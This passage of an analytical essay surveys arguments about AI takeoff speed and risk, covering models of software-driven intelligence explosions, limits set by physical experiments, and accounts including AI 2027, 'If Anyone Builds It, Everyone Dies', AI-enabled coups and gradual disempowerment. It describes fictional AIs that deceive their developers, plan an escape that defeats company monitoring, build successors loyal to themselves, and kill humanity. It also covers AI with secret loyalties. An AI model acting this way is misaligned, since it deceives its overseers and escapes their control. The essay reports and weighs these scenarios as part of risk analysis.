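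In a simple version of such a model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes three months. If *r* is 1.3, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take 16 months. If *r* is 0.9, they take 43 months. Whether *r* is above 1 matters enormously in the long run, but software can still improve a thousandfold in under four years when *r* is slightly below 1.

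Researchers estimate *r* from past progress, when compute was growing, so their estimates can be too high. Davidson gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in very large ones. If a company measures the benefit after scaling up, the result includes a gain that would not occur during an explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with old ones every few months, before compute has grown much.

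He illustrates the correction with a company that measures an annual efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold, which would have been 2.5-fold with constant compute. If research inputs double each year, the correction lowers *r* from 1.7 to 1.3, and the model still predicts an explosion. If inputs grow 2.7-fold, it lowers *r* from 1.2 to 0.9, and the model no longer predicts one. Knowing the correction's rough size may therefore not be enough to tell whether the model predicts an explosion.

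Whitfill and his co-authors built a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. A software-only explosion is impossible in their model, and slower growth in compute means slower growth in time horizons. The model fits the data from 2019 to 2025, but compute and ability both grew so steadily that the data can't show what would happen if one of them sped up or slowed down. The acceleration at Anthropic is more informative because ability sped up while training compute did not, but it fits their model quite well if Tadepalli is right about the compute for experiments.

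### Waiting for experiments

Even an intelligence explosion in software might not quickly give an AI the physical power that the founding authors expected. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) lists the conditions for a fast takeover. A superintelligent AI must exist, already know what it needs or find it out quickly, quickly turn that knowledge into control of the world, and then use its power harmfully. Luuk, who works at Pfizer, thinks these conditions are most likely to fail where the AI has to learn something new through physical experiments.

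His model treats intelligence as skill at choosing which idea to test. A researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share *p* of all ideas would work, the chance of a successful choice is β + (1 − β)*p*. If *p* is one in a hundred, an ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds 10.9 percent of the time. A perfect chooser always succeeds, so it is 9.2 times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed 1/0.1, or ten, however rare good ideas become.

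Suppose each test takes a week and a technology needs a hundred successes, one after another. The ordinary researcher needs almost eighteen years. The perfect chooser needs about two, which is still far longer than the weeks or hours of the founding texts. In Luuk's simulations, when each test took a hundred times as long, even a perfect chooser took about 95 times as long. Compulsory approvals also slowed it down. In a digital setting, they cut the advantage of a superintelligent agent over an ordinary one from 8.6 to 2.8.

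The limit of ten comes from the assumption that ordinary researchers choose well a tenth of the time. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the limit is a thousand. The model also keeps the length of each test fixed, but a very capable AI might design shorter tests, run many at once or replace some of them with simulations. Luuk has shown that good judgement can't remove the wait for results, but hasn't shown how long that wait would be.

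He accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work, including hacking and much of AI research. An AI might therefore improve itself very quickly but then need months or years to build anything new, giving rivals and governments time to respond. That delay offers less protection if the AI belongs to somebody who already has factories, soldiers and weapons. Luuk's chain also includes this case, since an AI that gains control of an existing dangerous system doesn't need to invent one. A president with a loyal AI would already have such control.

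## Where the assumptions stand in current accounts of AI risk

The founding authors hardly considered the danger of a president whose AI obeys him, but by 2025 some researchers worried most about leaders like that. Others still worried most about an AI that obeys nobody, and several made arguments that no longer depended on a takeoff.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), the online essay *Foom & Doom 1*, and the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and four co-authors, 2025) focus mainly on misaligned takeover. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) worry about people seizing power with AI that obeys them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect very fast progress and list many dangers it would bring.

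Three other accounts don't depend on a takeoff. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence as AI replaces them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms that add up to a collapse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects.

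| Account | Fast progress? | Sudden jump? | One winner? | Is alignment hard? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foom & Doom 1* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misaligned takeover |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Likely, but not required | Likely, but not required | Not required | Extremely | Misaligned takeover |
| *AI 2027* | Yes, within months | No | A few leading projects | Yes, but more time helps | Misaligned takeover, then rule by a small group |
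| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Makes the danger worse | Not required | Makes the danger worse | The AI obeys somebody | Human seizure of power |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Yes, a century's progress in a decade | Not required | Not required | Uncertain | Several at once |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not required | No | No | Danger remains even if it is easy | Gradual loss of human influence |
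| Kasirzadeh | Not required | Only in the final collapse | No | Not central | Accumulating harms |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | In capabilities, less so in effects | No | No | Not central | Institutions that fail to adapt |

Only *Foom & Doom 1* keeps all four founding assumptions. Its author expects a new kind of AI to appear suddenly in a world that isn't ready for it. This AI would be far more powerful than language models and need much less computing power. The steady progress of language models is weak evidence against this forecast because the forecast is about a different kind of AI. For the same reason, little evidence can support the forecast until that AI exists.

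### Why it might not matter who builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers grow AI systems through training, without understanding what training produces. They therefore reach MIRI's familiar conclusion that nobody can choose a superintelligence's goals, so it doesn't matter who builds one.

Their argument no longer depends on a fast takeoff. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an answer on the book's website, they call rapid recursive self-improvement "decently likely" but say it isn't required, only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. Speed still affects how soon people must act. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel the rest, so anyone who waited for the halfway point before paying attention would have had almost no time left.

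They still expect thresholds like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and think an AI might become far more capable than the others after a modest increase in size or a fix to one weakness, such as poor long-term memory. By their own figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years. The models became much more useful but did not get far ahead of everyone else's, so if there is a threshold, size alone probably doesn't determine it.

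Collier's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, argues that its conclusion still depends on a takeoff that the book barely defends. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people get only one chance to align a superintelligence. Collier replied that if AI improves continuously, people can learn from weaker systems and get several chances. She also noticed that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AIs by hand, so the argument can't depend on the fact that developers now grow them.

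Replying to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier withdrew her claim that the book needs a classic intelligence explosion. She still thought it needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors, and pointed to the book's story about an AI called Sable. In the story, a company lets Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and it forms an escape plan that leads to a takeover within months.

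A defender answered that Sable's predecessors had probably had similar thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them, and that any continuous story must include a first time that such a plan works. The defender compared Sable's three technical improvements to those that separated GPT-4.5 from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another commenter thought Collier still had a point, because Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes the company's monitoring fail.

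The defender is right that a smooth increase in ability can end in a sudden escape. But this shows that earlier experience might not be enough, and the book's title is true only if it can't be enough. Collier was willing to grant that the chance of catastrophe is unacceptably high, but she doubted that catastrophe is certain, partly because a takeover might need biological experiments that even a superintelligence couldn't skip. Lawfare's reviewer likewise thought the book hadn't settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed, or what would happen before the first superhuman AI.

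The difference between a high chance and certainty affects policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MacAskill has put the risk of AI takeover between about 1 and 40 percent and wants to try many remedies at once. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defense of the book, accused him of putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. MacAskill answered that this better described the book's plan.

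### Two endings to one scenario

*AI 2027* is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, so the self-improvement is recursive but doesn't depend on a single breakthrough. China steals one of the models and stays close behind. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system has been deceiving them, and a small committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

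In the first ending, the committee fears losing to China and carries on. The system designs a successor that is loyal to the system itself. This successor becomes indispensable to the government and the army. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, so neither AI has to defeat the other, and it eventually kills humanity with biological weapons.

In the second ending, the committee slows down, brings in outside experts and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. This works, but the resulting superintelligence obeys the committee. A handful of people then have more power than any government in history, and everyone else depends on their restraint. This ending is not meant as a recommendation.

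The two endings combine the alignment problem and the political problem in one story. Solving alignment here leaves a committee in control of the AI, whereas in the founding texts it usually led directly to an AI that cared about everybody.

Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, described the American-Chinese race as dangerously accelerating the path to superintelligence. Collier preferred the scenario to *If Anyone Builds It* for a related reason. In the scenario, humanity fails because of plausible decisions that people could have made differently.

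The best objection to the scenario is that it moves too fast. It goes from AI that helps programmers to superintelligence in little more than a year, which could happen only if experiments, chip supplies and a lack of new ideas did not seriously delay automated research. The speed-up Anthropic measured makes the early part of the scenario more believable, but it is only a doubling, far below the pace the later parts require. If the same events took ten years, the committee could change its mind several times, and voters could replace some of its members.

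### The same premises with an obedient AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar begin with an obstacle that Bostrom had also noted. A coup needs many people, and any of them might refuse or talk. If each person in a conspiracy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 10,000 people has about a one in 22,000 chance of staying secret (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only twenty people, that chance rises to 98 percent.

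They identify three things that make such a coup easier:

- AI systems may be openly loyal to one leader, as when a president orders a robot army built to follow his personal commands.
- Systems may have secret loyalties, which remain when the army or the civil service starts using them.
- A few people may have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

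The founding premises return in the argument about exclusive access. Suppose a company is four months ahead when its AI takes over its research, and this lets the company alone work ten times as fast. In those four months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. Its director could then have abilities that no other company or government department can match. Yudkowsky used fast progress inside one project to argue that an AI would rule its makers. Davidson and his co-authors also assume this fast progress, but they change one premise, that nobody can make the AI obey, and argue that the makers could rule everybody else.

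People at MIRI agree with much of this. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an actor with superintelligence would in principle probably have a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He and Davidson could therefore agree about how large the advantage would be but disagree about whether any human could gain it.

The fear of coups doesn't depend entirely on a fast takeoff. A president could replace reluctant soldiers with machines that obey orders over ten years, even while foreign companies sell equally good machines to other countries. Slower progress gives courts and legislatures more time to notice, but the extra time helps only if they object.

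The proposed remedies include AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent checks for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for more than one part of government. Wider access can reduce power concentration but also increase misuse, because software that lets a legislature defend itself against the president's hackers may also help people attack hospitals.

MIRI's policy carries the opposite risk, because if a few authorities supervise every large collection of chips, a would-be dictator knows which authorities to capture. Alignment research can also help would-be dictators, and Nielsen adds that much of it, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Both are reasons to work on who controls AI as well as on methods for controlling it.

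### More than one problem at a time

MacAskill and Moorhouse share the founding authors' belief that AI will advance quickly. But they reject what they call the all-or-nothing view, in which humanity either fails to align AI and loses everything, or succeeds and the AI solves all the remaining problems.

They base their case for speed on a comparison of two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. By their figures from early 2025, the computing used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms were making that computing three times as effective each year, and improvements after the main training were adding roughly another factor of three. Together these amount to more than a thirtyfold annual increase. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, they argue, total research effort will start growing far faster, and a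 century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

Human judgement wouldn't speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the twentieth century's discoveries while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

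"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) lists "grand challenges" that include rule by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, the treatment of digital minds that may deserve moral concern, and ownership of resources in space. Several disasters could therefore occur during a takeoff that lasts years, any of them before or after the alignment problem is solved.

People who think alignment is almost hopeless will object that challenges other than alignment can wait because nobody will survive to face them, while those who think alignment is easy will object that superintelligent advisers can deal with them later. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to the second objection that some challenges arrive before the advisers do, and that some solutions stop being available.

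An agreement to share power is a good example. Suppose three equally strong countries each value sole control of the future at 100, an equal share at 80, and losing at 0. They value a share at 80 because a third of an immensely rich world is nearly as good as all of it. Before the race, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, which has an expected value of about 33, so all three prefer the agreement. After one has won, it can keep 100 or accept 80, so it no longer has a selfish reason to sign, even though its advisers may be able to draft a perfect treaty.

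Their reply to the first objection is weaker. If misaligned takeover has a 95 percent probability, most effort should go into preventing it. Their broad agenda makes sense if the probability is much lower, or if work on the other problems also helps with alignment, as better government decisions probably would.

### Losing control without a takeoff

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, each institution has less reason to do what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can ignore a general strike, and the companies can use their wealth to lobby for rules that make them even less dependent on people.

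In this account, no AI has to plan a takeover, and every system may do what its immediate user asks. Competition pushes people to automate, and they lose influence through choices that each look sensible. Christiano's story about measurable goals had a similar outcome, but it required AI systems that pursued the wrong things.

The best reply is that the machines still have owners. If AI is obedient, shareholders and voters could ask it whether they are losing control and what to do about it. A pension fund might learn from its AI that its investments are helping to disenfranchise its own members. But knowing this doesn't help much if every other fund keeps investing, and competition may force owners to leave more and more decisions to their AI systems. If the owners keep control while everyone else loses it, power becomes concentrated without a coup.

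Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an advanced AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations together weaken society. For example, false videos make people distrust the news, so when hackers shut down the power grid, nobody believes the government's instructions. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

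She argues that misuse the founding authors would have considered minor could lead to an existential catastrophe. This depends on damage accumulating faster than societies repair it. But banks improve their security after a theft, and governments pass laws after a scandal. The British finding that ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all recent AI-assisted attacks suggests that a lot of repair is still possible. She also needs to explain why the final collapse would be permanent, since societies have recovered from wars and plagues that killed a large part of their population.

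Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put even more weight on institutions. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. An AI might prove a theorem overnight, but a hospital that wants to reorganise its wards around AI has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and find out whether patients do better.

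They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They propose reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. These measures would help against criminals, accidents and careless companies, however fast takeoff is.

Slow institutions can set the pace for most of the economy without slowing the few uses of AI where fast progress would be most dangerous. A developer can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training it. Hackers don't need institutional approval to use AI, and a leader planning a coup may remove the rules that slow everyone else down.

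### Bostrom after *Superintelligence*

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagined that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept such ordinary materials from everyone, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

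Suppose a thousand people can make a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent a year, so civilisation can't last even though almost everyone behaves well.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He considered two remedies, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In one version of the policing, everybody would wear a device that continuously records what they do.

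Here the danger comes from misuse by individuals, where in Bostrom's earlier book it came from a runaway AI, and no takeoff is necessary. But the remedy again involves something close to a singleton, with the same danger of tyranny. Bostrom knew this and did not simply recommend total surveillance. Someone who fears tyranny as much as bombs would look first for defences that don't need central surveillance, such as better vaccines and controls on a few essential ingredients.

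Bostrom's 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* considers an arrangement in which private companies develop human-level and more advanced AI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. Bostrom compares it with a secret national project like the Manhattan Project and with international bodies like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The advantage of open global investment is that it uses existing laws and markets. If a Brazilian pension fund and the Indian government own part of the leading company, they have a stake in its success and a reason not to sabotage it.

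This is more practical than asking a company to promise to give away its profits above a trillion dollars. But rich people can buy more shares than poor ones, and dividends don't give shareholders a say in what the AI does. The host government could also seize the company. If takeoff gives the company or its government a decisive advantage, foreign shareholders have only a legal claim against a party that no longer needs to obey the law. The plan therefore works best if progress is gradual enough for courts to keep their power, or if the shareholders have secured real control beforehand.

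In his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence from the point of view of people already alive. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive now will die without a great advance in medicine. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,000. Launching it increases the person's expected remaining life if (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is greater than 40, where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *p* below 96 percent.

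Bostrom also considers factors such as how quickly safety improves, how good the extra years would be, and how much less each additional year might be worth. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He had concluded in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that safety should come far ahead of speed. Much of the difference arises because the earlier paper counted all the people who might ever live.

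Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, said that the thought of policymakers reading the paper gave him nightmares. In an exchange with a reader of his blog, he doubted that ordinary people would accept such a gamble and thought somebody should at least ask them. He also thought it wishful to put the risk of extinction under present conditions as low as 20 percent. The reader would have accepted a 1 percent risk in exchange for lives of a thousand years, and feared that humanity would otherwise destroy itself or end up in a dictatorship.

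Haggstrom's point about consent is the stronger of his two points because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. A patient can refuse an operation, but people who don't want superintelligence would be subjected to it along with everyone else. The short pause also raises an old problem, because a developer can stop just before the end only if it is far enough ahead or its rivals stop too. If it is far enough ahead, the rest of the world has to trust it during the pause.

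### How much still turns on takeoff

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) uses several language models to analyze arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The models break each argument into premises, pair optimists with pessimists, and search for the earliest points where their reasoning conflicts. A later revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

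On existential risk, about 40 percent of these points were about cause and effect, 26 percent were forecasts, 19 percent were about facts, and 11 percent were about values. The guests mostly agreed that extinction would be bad but disagreed about how AI would behave. This is encouraging, because experiments and experience can help with such questions.

The researchers also sorted the causal arguments under five questions. The counts below include an argument once for each mechanism in their catalogue that it supports.

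| Question | Optimistic arguments | Pessimistic arguments | Share of all 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it? | 29 | 35 | 30% |
| How quickly can decisive capability emerge? | 21 | 35 | 26% |
| Will AI protect humanity or replace it? | 20 | 16 | 17% |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 | 15% |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 12 | 16 | 13% |

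Takeoff is still one of the two largest subjects, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the arguments, and even that is probably an overestimate. The most common pessimistic argument under this heading, with 11 of the 35 entries, is that technology in general grows faster than human wisdom. This argument covers biotechnology and deliberate abuse as well as AI, and it doesn't depend on the idea of a seed AI.

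Seven speakers feared that concentrated AI power would allow authoritarian control, and twelve feared that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. Eight others were less worried about AI itself because they saw it as a tool and thought the danger came from the people directing it. They were counted among the optimists, although a tool that lets one person rule everyone else is also a reason to worry.

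Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and Fridman's choice of guests affects every number. The result also depends on the method. In the first version of the study, the models traced the disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the fears overblown, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, to whether people can control AI through its design. In the revision, Truong and colleagues trace it instead to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures is any guide.
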